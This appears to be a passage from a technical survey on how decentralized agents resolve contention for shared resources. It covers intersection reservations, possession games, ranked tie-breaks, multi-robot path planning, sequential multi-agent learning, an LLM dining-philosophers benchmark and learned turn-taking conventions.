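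In the third case, drivers can take a main road in 80 seconds or a smaller one in 60, but the smaller one carries only 1,200 cars an hour. A traffic light where the two roads meet again delays cars from the smaller road by about 30 seconds, so all 1,800 drivers an hour take the main road and traffic flows freely. First come, first served removes the delay. Every driver then chooses the smaller road, and the queue to enter it grows by 600 cars an hour for as long as the demand lasts.

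Levin and colleagues then simulated parts of the road network of Austin, Texas, with only driverless cars. The table shows average travel time per car, in minutes.

| Part of the network | Share of expected demand | Existing control | First come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamar and 38th Street, five junctions with lights | 100% | 26.4 | 32.5 |
| I-35 motorway, ordinary merging | 70% | 5.4 | 15.6 |
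| Downtown, 546 junctions | 100% | 15.5 | 7.5 |

Downtown, first come, first served cut travel time by 58% at 70% of expected demand and by 51% at full demand. Levin and colleagues attribute these savings to the grid, where most junctions join roads of similar size and drivers can avoid a busy one. The savings were smaller at full demand because a traffic light wastes the most time when there is little cross traffic to stop for. Lamar and 38th Street are busy main roads with small roads feeding into them, as in the first two cases. On I-35, most of the extra delay fell on cars joining the motorway. Levin and colleagues weren't sure why, but suggest that its three lanes could send requests faster than a one-lane ramp, since only the car at the front of a lane can send one. The rule therefore favoured the small road in one place and the large road in another, depending on which could send requests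 first.

These results are compatible with Dresner and Stone's, which came from one junction with equal roads. The weakness is in granting requests in the order they arrive, not in reservations in general, because a reservation program can copy any traffic light by accepting only the cars that would have a green signal. Levin (2017), in *Conflict-point formulation of intersection control for autonomous vehicles*, goes further and blames the whole exchange of requests and answers for severely limiting efficiency. Levin instead has the program assign each car its reservation.

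In *Intersection Auctions and Reservation-Based Control in Dynamic Traffic Assignment*, Levin and Boyles let drivers bid for priority at junctions and compared the results with first come, first served. Much of the gain over first come, first served came from the randomness that the bids introduced, which gave longer queues of cars a larger share of the junction. Presumably a line of thirty cars is more likely than a line of three to contain a high bidder. This is some evidence that a random order works better than first come, first served where traffic is uneven, but it isn't a clean test of a lottery, since the drivers were also bidding.

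### Keeping what one has claimed

A reservation lasts for a single crossing, but an agent that arrives first at a field or a parking space may keep holding it. If no software enforces the claim, other agents need a reason to respect it.

The biologist John Maynard Smith answered this with a game, which *Ownership and trade from evolutionary games* (Yee, 2003) applies to human property. Two equally strong individuals meet over something worth *V*. A Hawk fights, and a Dove gives way to a Hawk. Two Hawks each win half the time and each lose *h* in the fight, so each averages *V*/2 − *h*. Two Doves settle at random without fighting. A Possessor fights like a Hawk when it already holds the thing and gives way like a Dove when it doesn't. The table shows the row player's average payoff if *V* is 10, *h* is 8 and each individual is the holder half the time.

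| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove | Against a Possessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Possessor | −1.5 | 7.5 | 5 |

In a population of Possessors, a Possessor earns 5 per meeting, more than a Hawk or a Dove would, so neither can spread. Biologists call such a strategy evolutionarily stable. Without Possessors, the population settles at 62.5% Hawks and averages about 1.9 per meeting, because fights consume most of the prize. Possession prevents this loss by giving two equal rivals a visible difference and a shared rule for using it.

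The convention holds only if the loss from fighting exceeds the gain. If *h* were 3, a Hawk among Possessors would earn 6, and players would stop respecting ownership. Yee's proof also covers only these three strategies. By the same arithmetic, a population in which the newcomer always wins would be just as stable against Hawks and Doves. The model therefore explains why a population might follow some rule based on who came first, but not why the first arrival should win. One reason Yee suggests is that owners probably value their property more than intruders do and can defend it better.

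Yee also describes an experiment by Larry Gilbert on swallowtail butterflies, whose males hold hilltops where females come to mate. Intruders usually retreat after a brief contest. Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in a dark room on its days off, so that each behaved as the sole owner. When he released both on the same day, they fought for many minutes and injured each other seriously. Gilbert never published the study, because a virus killed the butterflies before he finished, but another researcher reported similar behaviour in a related species. Robots whose clocks disagree are in the same position as the two males, because each has a valid record of having come first.

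Defending a claim has costs too. Hartley (2019), in *The continuing evolution of ownership*, models individuals who can gather a resource worth *v* at a cost *c*, or demand it from someone who has. If challengers win a share *P* of fights and each fight costs the defender *f*, first possession survives as long as

$$(1-P)\,v > f + c$$

With *v* = 10, *f* = 3 and *c* = 2, the convention breaks down once challengers win more than half the fights. Hartley uses the model to explain why people mostly hand over what they acquire to their group, a ruler or the holder of a legal title. In a simulator whose software enforces the occupied flag, challengers never win, so ownership can become established without anyone defending it.

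In *Competing for Resources*, De Mulatier, Pinneri and colleagues studied agents that never fight over resources. The resources give different rewards, and each serves one agent at a time. An agent that tries an occupied resource must look for another, which reduces its total reward. The researchers found two kinds of equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. When the system is uncrowded, the agents share the resources equally. In reinforcement-learning simulations, agents settled on different sets of resources but earned the same average reward.

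When the system is crowded, some agents earn more than others by becoming the regular owners of a resource with a medium payoff. Such a resource probably attracts fewer rivals than the best one, so its owner loses less to failed attempts. In the simulations, chance during learning determined which agents became owners. An agent that happened to find the resource free early on had reason to return, and each return made it more likely that others would find it taken and look elsewhere.

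## Fixed and rotating rankings

A ranked tie-break gives a contested resource to the claimant that ranks highest in an order agreed beforehand, such as a list of ID numbers. Arriving early brings no advantage, so agents have no reason to race.

Agents can also use an order to avoid conflicts altogether. In serial dictatorship, agents take turns in rank order, each picking from the resources that are left. Each agent does best by taking its favourite of these, so it doesn't need to know what the others want. If no agent is indifferent between two resources, no other allocation would help one agent without hurting another. But as with robots that arrive one at a time, the total depends on the order and can be low. The three robots get 17 if B picks first and A second, but only 6 if C picks first and B second.

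When all agents claim at the same moment, a known ranking helps because a low-ranked agent can stop contesting what it would lose. Suppose the three robots know one another's values and each charger picks among its claimants by lottery. B always claims charger 1, since even a one-in-three chance of 9 is worth more to it than charger 2. The robots can then settle into a pattern where A has charger 2 and C contests charger 1 with B, for an average total of 14.5, or get stuck in a worse one where A contests charger 1 and C has charger 2, for an average of 12.5. If the chargers instead rank B above A above C, A expects to lose charger 1 to B and claims charger 2. C can't win either charger, and the total is 17.

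A ranking that doesn't suit the values can be worse than the lottery. Ranking the robots A, B, C gives only 12.

### Rewards that arrive one at a time

Ranks do much better than lotteries in some settings where all agents place the same value on each resource. *Prophet Inequality with Competing Agents* (Ezra, Feldman and Kupfer, 2021) studies *k* agents who watch rewards arrive one by one. The agents know each reward's distribution in advance, but not its value until it arrives. They must then decide immediately whether to claim it. Unclaimed rewards are lost, and an agent that wins a reward leaves the game. The benchmark is *S*, the expected sum of the *k* highest rewards, which only a prophet who knew every value in advance could collect.

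If a lottery settles ties, each agent can secure at least *S*/(2*k*) on average, whatever the others do. It claims every reward worth at least *T* = *S*/(2*k*) until it wins one. The proof has four steps:

1. Let *p* be the probability that the agent wins something. Whatever it wins is worth at least *T*, which contributes *pT*.
2. Some rewards are worth more than *T*. The *k* highest alone exceed it by at least *S* − *kT* in total, which equals *kT*.
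3. When such a reward arrives, the agent is still in the game with probability at least 1 − *p*. It then wins with probability at least 1/*k*, because at most *k* agents are claiming. Its average share of the excess is therefore at least (1 − *p*)*kT*/*k*, or (1 − *p*)*T*.
4. The two contributions add up to *pT* + (1 − *p*)*T* = *T*.

Since every agent can do this, the group gets at least half of *S* in any equilibrium. It may get barely more than that. Suppose four agents see a run of rewards worth 1 each, followed by a last reward that is worth 401 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. The last reward is worth 4.01 on average. An agent that waits for it gets at least a quarter of that on average, or 1.0025, which is slightly better than taking a 1. So all four wait, and the group collects 4.01 on average, while the prophet averages 8.

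With a known ranking, only the top agent waits for the last reward. The other three would lose it, so each takes a reward of 1 instead, and the total payoff rises to 7.01. Jain's index of the four agents' expected payoffs falls from 1 to 0.64, although the three lower-ranked agents each give up only 0.0025.

Ezra and colleagues prove that under a ranking, selfish agents in equilibrium take the same rewards as a single planner with *k* picks. The planner accepts a reward if it clears a threshold, which is lower when more picks remain. The third-ranked remaining agent uses the threshold of a planner with three picks left. When a reward clears several agents' thresholds, the highest-ranked of them gets it, and those below move up. No agent can gain by deviating. For example, the third-ranked agent can't gain because the top three agents together can't beat a planner with three picks, and the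 third can't affect what the first two get.

From this, Ezra and colleagues derive that equilibrium welfare under a ranking is at least 1 − *O*(1/√*k*) of the prophet's total. With a hundred times as many agents, the bound on the shortfall is a tenth as large. The guarantee is weak for small groups, since even a single agent with no rivals can't be sure of more than half the prophet's total. The agent ranked *i*th can always secure half the expected value of the *i*th highest reward.

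### Serving the longest job first

A resource can also rank its claimants by what they request. In *Coordination Mechanisms*, Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Nanavati consider selfish owners who each send one job to one of *m* machines and want it finished as early as possible. Before knowing what the jobs will be, the designer chooses only each machine's rule for ordering its jobs and any delays it adds. Each machine has information only about the jobs sent to it.

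The price of anarchy measures how much selfish choice can cost under such a rule. It is the cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost, where the cost here is the time at which the last job finishes. A value of 1 means no loss. Immorlica, Li and colleagues (2006), in *Coordination Mechanisms for Selfish Scheduling*, collected and extended the bounds:

| Order on each machine | Identical machines | Machines of different speeds | Any time for each job on each machine |
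|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest job first | 2 − 1/*m* | grows like log *m* | grows like *m* |
| Longest job first | 4/3 − 1/(3*m*) | between 1.52 and 1.59 | no limit |
| Random order | 2 − 2/(*m* + 1) | grows like log *m* / log log *m* | grows like *m* |

On two identical machines, the bounds are 1.5 for shortest first, about 1.17 for longest first and 1.33 for random order. Longest first does best because the short jobs come last and even out the loads. Given jobs of one, one and two hours, shortest first puts a one-hour job on each machine and the two-hour job behind one of them. The last job finishes after three hours, when two would have been enough. On a single machine, shortest first gives the lowest average finishing time, which these bounds don't measure.

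Christodoulou and colleagues give a ratio of 3/2 rather than 4/3 for random order on two machines because they also count equilibria in which owners choose machines at random. If the owners of two equal jobs each choose a machine by coin toss, the jobs land on the same machine half the time, so the last one finishes after 1.5 job lengths on average. With *m* machines, such collisions make the ratio grow like log *m* / log log *m*.

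To reach 4/3 − 1/(3*m*), a designer therefore has to remove every reason for owners to choose between machines at random. In the mechanism of Christodoulou and colleagues, each machine runs the longest job first, breaks ties between equal jobs by list order, and adds a tiny delay of its own. With nine machines, for example, machine 8 releases a job that would finish at 1.362 at 1.368, so that the last digit identifies the machine. No owner is indifferent between two machines, and only one equilibrium remains.

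However, ranking the longest jobs first rewards exaggeration. Immorlica and colleagues point out that an owner can pad a job with empty work to move it up the queue. A robot could likewise ask for a longer charge than it needs.

The rule can also give poor results when a job's length depends on the machine, much as a charger's value depends on the robot. Suppose two jobs are on separate machines where each takes 100 hours, and each would take one hour on the other machine. If one job moved, longest first would place it behind the 100-hour job already there, and it would finish at 101 hours. Neither job moves, so they take 100 hours when swapping machines would let both finish in one. The 100 could be any number, so the table shows no limit on how much worse the result can be.

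Immorlica and colleagues prove that no fixed order shared by all *m* machines can keep the price of anarchy below log₂ *m* once some jobs can use only some machines. In a four-machine version of their example, job 1 can run anywhere, job 2 on machines 1 to 3, job 3 on machines 1 and 2, and job 4 only on machine 1. Each job takes an hour, and all four could finish within the first hour. If the machines serve lower-numbered jobs first, however, job 1 can choose machine 1 and job 2 machine 2, since neither would finish sooner elsewhere. Job 3 then queues behind job 1, and job 4 finishes in the third hour. The same problem arises under any other fixed order if the jobs are renumbered to match.

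More elaborate rules at the machine come close to that limit even when each job's length differs from machine to machine. *An almost ideal coordination mechanism for unrelated machine scheduling* (2016) presents one such rule, DCOORD, whose price of anarchy grows only logarithmically and whose best equilibrium stays within a constant factor of the optimum.

### Drawing the order by lot

If the agents draw their ranks at random, each has the same chance of every position, and two agents with the same values have the same prospects. The timing of the draw affects how much they can expect to receive. In the example with the 401 prize, a lottery among the agents who claim the last reward gives each 1.0025 on average. If the same four agents draw ranks before any reward arrives, each can expect a quarter of 7.01, or about 1.75. The agents can run the draw themselves by broadcasting random numbers,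 as in Diamond Attention.

Random serial dictatorship, in which agents pick in a randomly drawn order, still loses value. For the three robots, it gives an average of 6 to A, 3.67 to B and 2.33 to C, a total of 12 out of a possible 17. Reaching 17 would mean never giving C a charge, so some of this loss comes from treating the robots equally.

In other cases, a random order leaves every agent worse off than they would be under another method that treats them equally. Suppose robots P and Q prefer charger 1, R and S prefer charger 2, and each values its favourite at 10, the other charger at 2 and no charger at 0. The first two robots in the order get the chargers. One time in three they have the same favourite, and the second has to take the charger it likes less, so each robot averages 4.33. If P and Q draw lots for charger 1 while R and S draw lots for charger 2, each robot averages 5.

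### Ranks that rise with waiting

A fixed ranking can starve the agent at the bottom. Planners for fleets of robots can avoid this by letting ranks change as the robots move. In Priority Inheritance with Backtracking (PIBT), a method for multi-agent path finding, a planner repeats the following steps:

1. Go through the robots from the highest rank to the lowest. Each reserves the cell it prefers for the next step, usually the neighbouring cell closest to its goal.
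2. If a lower-ranked robot occupies that cell, it temporarily inherits the higher rank and must choose its own move at once. It may pass the rank on to a robot in its way, and so on along a chain.
3. If the last robot in the chain has nowhere to go, the robot that pushed it tries its next choice.
4. Once every robot has a move, carry the moves out. Raise the rank of each robot still on its way, and reset the rank of each robot at its goal.

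*Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) traces inheritance to earlier work on resource scheduling. Inheritance solves a problem that rank alone creates. Suppose a top-ranked robot is stuck behind a low-ranked one, which can move aside only into a cell that a middle-ranked robot also wants. Without inheritance, the middle-ranked robot takes the cell and the top-ranked robot stays stuck.

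*Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) explains that on maps where every pair of neighbouring cells lies on a loop, the top-ranked robot always reaches its goal eventually and then drops to the bottom, so every robot has a turn at the top. In a dead end, a robot may have no way out except through the robot pushing it, in which case both stop for good. Even on suitable maps, each robot is guaranteed only to reach its goal at least once. Robots can keep pushing one another off their goals and never all be there at the same time.

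*Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (Tao, Yu and Hu, 2026) adapts PIBT to robots that must turn before moving in a new direction. Ordinary PIBT assumes that a robot due to leave its cell will be gone by the next step, but a turning robot is still there. In the adapted planner, a robot waits if the one ahead is still turning. When a group of robots needs to move in a circle, they all move together if they face the right way. Otherwise, those facing the wrong way turn while the others wait.

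Tao and colleagues also added two mechanisms to handle deadlock and endless pushing. One detects when two robots block each other and makes the higher-ranked robot back away so that they can swap places. The other counts how often one robot has pushed another and, if the pattern persists, makes the pushed robot look for another route. The planner solved problems with up to 1,000 robots within seconds, and they also ran it on real TurtleBot4 robots. A single program plans all the moves, so the ranking organises central planning rather than replacing it.

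Designers also have to decide what should raise a robot's rank. *Optimization of Edge Directions and Weights for Mixed Guidance Graphs* (2026) compares ranking by the time since a robot last reached a goal with ranking by closeness to the next one. Ranking by time initially did better on an open 48-by-48 map, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers optimised the directions and costs that steer robots across the map. Good traffic rules can therefore matter more than the choice of ranking.

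### Policies that act in sequence

Learning agents can also choose in order. The Multi-Agent Transformer, which Wen, Kuba and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem*, uses the kind of network behind language models. One part reads all the agents' observations, and another produces their actions one at a time, based on those observations and the actions already chosen.

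The method rests on a theorem about advantages. The advantage of an action is how much more reward it brings than the current policy would on average. For agents in any order,

$$A(o, a^1, \dots, a^n) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A^m(o, a^1, \dots, a^{m-1}, a^m)$$

where *o* is what the agents observe and each term on the right is the advantage of agent *m*'s action given the actions before it. In the XOR game, where two agents earn 1 if their actions differ, agents that choose at random average 0.5. Whatever agent 1 picks, the average is still 0.5, so its advantage is 0. Agent 2 then picks the other action and raises the reward to 1, for an advantage of 0.5, which is also the advantage of the pair. If each agent in turn picks an action with a positive advantage, the joint action has one too. Ten robots with five moves each have to compare only 50 options in total, although there are nearly ten million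 joint actions.

Acting in sequence differs from serial dictatorship because the agents share one reward. Under serial dictatorship, if A chooses first among the three robots and charger 1 is worth most to it, A takes charger 1. An agent trained on the team's total can learn to take charger 2 instead, which leaves charger 1 for B and leads to a total of 17.

Wen and colleagues compared their network, in which agents choose in sequence, with a variant in which each agent chooses without seeing the others' actions. Across 15 StarCraft battles, the sequential version won more often in ten and tied in five. Its largest lead was 100% to 86.9%, in a battle with 25 identical marines on each side. A standard shared policy without a sequence also won every game there, so acting in order wasn't necessary. StarCraft is probably a mild test of sequential choice, since two units can usually attack the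 same enemy without wasting effort.

Sequential choice is slow in use because each agent has to wait for those before it to choose. If passing on an action takes 20 milliseconds, ten robots need about 200 milliseconds for every step. Training avoids this delay because the earlier actions are already recorded, so the network can process all the agents at once. Every choice also depends on all the agents' observations, so the robots must share them or let one computer choose for everyone, which is closer to central control than to decentralised execution.

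The agents must also agree on the order, which they can set by ID number. If A and B each believe that the other goes first, both wait, and if each believes that it goes first, neither sees the other's choice. Wen and colleagues use an arbitrary order and reshuffle it at each training iteration. Their method needs this reshuffling to reach a policy that no single agent would want to change. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the order as a key choice because early agents influence later ones. Researchers have studied how order and team size affect performance in later variants.

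### Five philosophers and five forks

Language-model agents can also take turns. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested this on the dining philosophers problem, which Edsger Dijkstra formulated in 1965. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. At each step, a philosopher can grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release or wait. If all five grab their left forks and hold on to them, nobody ever eats, which is called a deadlock.

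When the philosophers act simultaneously and two want the same fork, the one with the lower number gets it. This ranking can't prevent the deadlock just described, because each philosopher reaches for a different fork and no tie occurs. With fixed turns, each philosopher sees which forks the earlier ones have taken, but this helps only if they use that information. If they all reach left regardless, they still deadlock.

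The table shows the results with no messages between agents, from 20 or 30 runs in each cell.

| Agents | Deadlock, simultaneous | Deadlock, in turns | Meals per step, simultaneous | Meals per step, in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
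| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Random actions | 13% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Acting in turns eliminated deadlock for three of the five models and reduced it for Grok, but didn't help Claude. About 36% of Claude's actions in turns were to wait, compared with 11% of Gemini's, and its agents stayed in standoffs until the 30-step limit, which the benchmark counts as deadlock. Hasan and BusiReddyGari suggest that a prompt discouraging waiting would probably reduce the deadlock rate. All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

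Taking turns also sharply reduced the number of meals, but part of that drop comes from how the benchmark counts steps. Its description is inconsistent: in one place all five philosophers act in turn within a step, and in another only one acts per step. The low meal counts fit one action per step. If that is right, agents taking turns had a fifth as many actions as agents acting simultaneously, and every model except Claude served more meals per action when taking turns.

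Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tried to reduce deadlock in simultaneous play for Gemini, the model that deadlocked most. One round of messages before each action barely changed the deadlock rate, which was 87%, while three rounds brought it to 0%. With ten philosophers instead of five, the rate fell to 10% without any messages. A prompt that told even-numbered philosophers to start with the right fork and odd-numbered ones with the left also eliminated deadlock. It produced 0.73 meals per step, more than any other five-philosopher condition, but had the lowest evenness score in the study, 0.41 on a scale based on the Gini coefficient. The lowest-number rule probably caused this unevenness, since under a fixed grabbing order the same philosophers keep competing for the same forks and the same ones win.

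## Conventions learned from repeated contests

When the same agents repeatedly contest the same resource, they can use earlier contests to settle who takes it next. The result is a convention, a stable pattern of who takes what in which no agent gains by deviating on its own. Conflicts then stop, so the tie-breaking rule is no longer used.

*Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning* (Cigler and Faltings, 2013) begins with two devices that share one radio channel. A device that transmits alone earns 1, and a silent device earns 0. If both transmit, both messages fail and each device loses *c*. In two of the game's equilibria, one device always transmits and the other always stays quiet. The channel is never wasted, but one device gets all of it. In the third equilibrium, each device transmits at random with probability 1/(*c* + 1), which the paper misprints as the probability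 of staying quiet. If *c* is 1, the channel then carries a message half the time, has a collision a quarter of the time and is idle the rest. Both devices average 0, the same as if they never transmitted.

If the game repeats, the devices can also take turns, which wastes nothing and gives each an average of 1/2, but they need some way of knowing whose turn it is.

### An agreed order of agents and actions

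A designer can supply the convention in advance. Craig Boutilier described imposed conventions for teams that share one reward in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996). The simplest kind uses an order of the agents and an order of the actions, both known to everyone. When several joint actions are equally good, each agent works through the same steps on its own:

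1. List the joint actions that tie for best.
2. Give the first agent the earliest action, in the agreed order, that it takes in any of them. Cross out the joint actions in which it does something else.
3. Do the same for the second agent, and so on, until one joint action is left.

Suppose robots P and Q face two equally good chargers. Each robot lists the two possible assignments, P at charger 1 with Q at charger 2, and the reverse. Both robots rank P before Q and charger 1 before charger 2, so P takes charger 1 and Q takes charger 2. They never choose the same charger and exchange no messages. But both must start from the same list, and their lists will differ if only one has noticed that charger 2 is broken.

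Agents without an agreed order can choose at random among the tied actions until they succeed and then repeat what worked, as in Musical Chairs. The failed attempts make a contested option worth less than it appears. Boutilier, in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, has agents account for this by including the state of their coordination in the state of the world when they plan. For example, suppose two robots earn a joint reward of 10 once they use different chargers, and lose 4 on each failed attempt. Random choices succeed half the time, so the robots fail once on average and can expect 6. They should therefore prefer an uncontested job worth 7. If they already have a convention for who uses which charger, they should choose the chargers, since they can expect the full 10.

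### A signal with no meaning

An imposed order always favours the same agent in the same situation. Cigler and Faltings's agents learn to share instead. At the start of each time slot, all of them see the same random integer from 1 to *K*. It carries no information about the game, and a clock or the last digits of a stock price would do. There are *N* agents and *C* channels, with at least as many agents as channels, and the agents always have something to send. Each keeps a table with one entry per value of the signal, which is either a channel or "stay quiet". They all run the same program:

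1. Fill every entry with a channel picked at random.
2. When the signal is *k*, look up entry *k*. If it is a channel, transmit there. If it is "stay quiet", pick a channel at random and listen.
3. After a successful transmission, keep the entry. After a collision, change it to "stay quiet" with probability *p*.
4. If the channel was free while listening, write that channel into entry *k*.

An agent that is alone on a channel for a given signal value stays there whenever that value comes up, because any other agent that listens will find the channel occupied. With two agents, one channel and *p* = 1/2, the agents waste an average of 2.5 slots per signal value before one of them has the channel. On average, two of these slots are collisions, and the other half slot is idle because both agents sometimes give up at once, find the channel free and start again.

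Cigler and Faltings prove that the agents reach a full, collision-free allocation for every value of the signal, and that the expected number of slots this takes is

$$O\!\left((K\log K+2K)\,\frac{C}{1-p}\left[C+\frac{\log N}{p}\right]+1\right)$$

The number of agents enters only through its logarithm, because each round of collisions removes a fixed fraction of the contenders. The factor *K* log *K* arises because a random signal takes a while to produce every value often enough. In simulations with 64 agents, the time grew roughly in proportion to *K*.

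A larger *K* makes the result fairer. Each value of the signal goes to a random set of winners, so an agent's share evens out over many values. Jain's index for the expected spread of shares is

$$J=\frac{CK}{CK+N-C}$$

Ten agents with one channel score 0.10 when *K* is 1, 0.53 when *K* is 10 and 0.90 when *K* is 81. A rota would score 1 when *K* is 10, but these agents get their slots at random, so each has a 35% chance of winning none.

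The pattern the agents learn is a correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In the usual version, a device picks an allocation at random and tells each agent its part, and no agent gains by disobeying while the others obey. With two radio devices, it would toss a coin and tell one to transmit and the other to be quiet. Such a device needs information about the game, but in Cigler and Faltings's scheme the signal can come from any source because the agents learn how to respond to it. Cigler and Faltings also tested two general learning methods that provably approach correlated equilibria. Both always ended with *C* agents holding the channels permanently.

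Cigler and Faltings report that another group ran the method on real wireless devices in 2011, using the transmitted data as the signal, and got two to three times the throughput of random access. A shared signal can also be useful beyond radio. In *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (2021), up to 64 learning agents shared a simulated fishery, each observing only its own history. With an arbitrary periodic signal such as the date, they developed conventions about when to fish and reached sustainable harvests.

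### Courtesy and quotas

Danassis and Faltings's *Courtesy as a Means to Coordinate* (2019) turned the scheme into a framework called CA3NONY. Under its courtesy rule, agents that collide back off with the same constant probability, however much the resource is worth to them. With *N* agents and *R* resources, the signal now cycles through *K* values, where *K* is *N*/*R* rounded up, which is just enough for every agent to have a turn. A monitor at each resource records who has used it, and an agent may succeed for only one value per cycle. Sixteen agents with four resources therefore need four values, and each agent gets exactly one slot in four.

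Danassis and Faltings compared CA3NONY with general-purpose bandit algorithms. With 16 agents and four resources, CA3NONY reached full use of the resources more than a hundred times faster than the bandits, which never reached it within a million steps. In larger simulations with up to 16,384 agents, it was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than EXP3, the fastest of the bandits. CA3NONY's Jain's fairness index was 1 throughout, while EXP3's was 0.25 with four resources, the same as if four of the 16 agents had held the resources permanently.

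The speed comparison favors the courteous agents because they start with a rule written for this problem. They leave occupied resources alone, whereas the bandits keep exploring and so keep colliding. The index of 1 follows from the quota and would hold for any learner that filled every slot under it. With four resources and no penalty for listening, CA3NONY's agents averaged a discounted payoff of 15.7, against −81 or worse for the bandits. When Danassis and Faltings penalized CA3NONY's agents as much for each listen as for a collision, their average fell to −22.4, which was still better than the bandits' payoff even though the bandits listened without penalty.

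### Backing off when it costs little

Cigler and Faltings's agents treat all channels as equally good. If the resources are worth different amounts to different agents, a fair rota can still waste a lot. Sending C to charger 1 as often as B would be even but inefficient. *Anytime Heuristic for Weighted Matching Through Altruism-Inspired Behavior* (2019) introduced ALMA, in which an agent backs off more readily when it loses little by switching. Each agent knows only its own values, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and whether its claims succeed. Danassis, Wiedemair and Faltings (2021), in *Improving Multi-agent Coordination by Learning to Estimate Contention*, describe the procedure:

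1. Claim the resource with the highest value.
2. After a collision, back off with probability 1 − loss, where the loss is the value of this resource minus the value of the next best.
3. After backing off, check resources one at a time from the most valuable down, and claim the first that is free.
4. Stop on winning a resource.

The probability never quite reaches 0 or 1, so that two stubborn agents can't block each other forever.

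In this example, the three robots' values are divided by 10, and waiting counts as an option worth 0. All three robots first claim charger 1. Moving to charger 2 would lose A 0.2, B 0.7 and C 0.1, so they back off with probabilities 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9. After the first collision, B is left alone at charger 1 in 50% of cases, A in 5% and C in 2%. If A and C then collide at charger 2, A is left alone there in 56% of cases and C in 6%. The most likely outcome, with B at charger 1, A at charger 2 and C waiting, is also the best allocation, with a total value of 17 before scaling, and the robots can reach it without revealing their values.

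When each agent is interested in only a limited number of resources, the time ALMA takes doesn't grow with the size of the whole problem. It can still go wrong, because an agent's next-best resource may not be free. In an example from Danassis and colleagues, three agents value three resources as follows:

| | Resource 1 | Resource 2 | Resource 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
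| Agent 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

Agents 1 and 3 collide at resource 1. Agent 3's estimated loss from leaving is only 0.1, so it usually leaves, finds agent 2 on resource 2 and ends up with nothing of value. The total is 2, although 2.5 was possible.

ALMA-Learning repeats the contest and corrects such estimates. If an agent starts at resource *r* and ends up with a less valuable resource *w*, it updates its estimate of the loss:

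$$\text{loss}(r) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,\text{loss}(r) + \alpha\,\big(u(r)-u(w)\big)$$

Here *u* is the agent's own value and α is the learning rate. With α = 0.5, agent 3's estimate rises from 0.1 to 0.55 after one bad round and to 0.775 after two. Its chance of backing off falls from 90% to 45% and then to 22.5%, and agent 1, which has a real alternative, gives way instead.

Each agent also keeps an average of its recent rewards from starting at each resource, and it moves its starting point when another resource has a higher average. If two agents want the same resource equally and each wins it half the time, starting there gives each of them about half its value, and one of them may do better by starting at a less popular one.

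The table shows how far the total value fell short of the best matching's. In the first column, agents used random serial dictatorship. Each range covers the averages for problems of different sizes.

| Test | Random order | ALMA | ALMA-Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values fall with distance on a map | 1.5–18.7% | 0–9.6% | 0–0.9% |
| Agents have nearly the same values | 8.1–12.9% | 3.0–10.6% | 1.3–2.3% |
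| Each resource is worth 0 or 1 | 0.1–14.7% | 0–16.9% | 0–0.4% |
| Scheduling meetings for 20 to 100 people | 0.2–18.4% | 0.1–8.7% | 0.1–4.8% |

ALMA-Learning usually needed between 32 and 512 repetitions. The meeting tests used schedules from IBM's software as the standard, and those schedules may not have been optimal. On a larger set of 280 meetings, ALMA-Learning came within 8.8% of an upper limit on what any schedule could achieve.

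Danassis and colleagues prove that agents eventually stop changing their starting resource, but two agents may settle on the same one and contest it every round. This makes the allocation fairer over time, since they win it in different rounds, but the repeated contests take time that the table's totals don't include.

Newer methods aim for the best convention, whereas ALMA finds a good one, but they need some communication. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) has each agent broadcast one random bit while the agents try out strategies. One bit can be enough if its probability depends on the sender's reward. For example, each agent could signal "content" with probability *e*<sup>*u*−1</sup>, where *u* is its reward between 0 and 1. Two agents would then both signal "content" at the same time 45% of the time under a plan that gives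 them rewards of 1 and 0.2, and 55% of the time under a plan that gives them 0.7 each. The plan with the larger total reward is therefore accepted more often, although neither agent knows the other's reward.

Kiremitci and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks*, extend such signals to agents that can reach only their current neighbours. Regret grows logarithmically with time, whether the goal is the largest total reward or proportional fairness. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Cooperative Agents in Mean-Field Control* (2025) proves that, in games that reward acting differently, even one round of copying better-rated policies from neighbours improves on learning alone. The proof relies on an assumption that isn't needed for the corresponding result in games that reward acting alike.

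### Learning to take turns

The methods so far give agents a rule that leads to a convention. Without such a rule, ordinary learners often don't find turn-taking. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested independent Q-learners on a game in which agents a few steps from a honey jar repeatedly choose to approach or stay put. An agent that arrives first and alone gets 100. If some but not all agents arrive together, each of them gets a small share, and if all arrive together, nobody gets anything.

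The CALT score measures turn-taking by sliding a window of *n* rounds along the record of *n* agents. It is 1 if every agent wins exactly once in every window, and ties and repeat winners lower it. If one agent wins every round, the score is 1/*n*², which the table adds for comparison.

| Agents | Trained Q-learners | Random moves | One agent always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
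| 3 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
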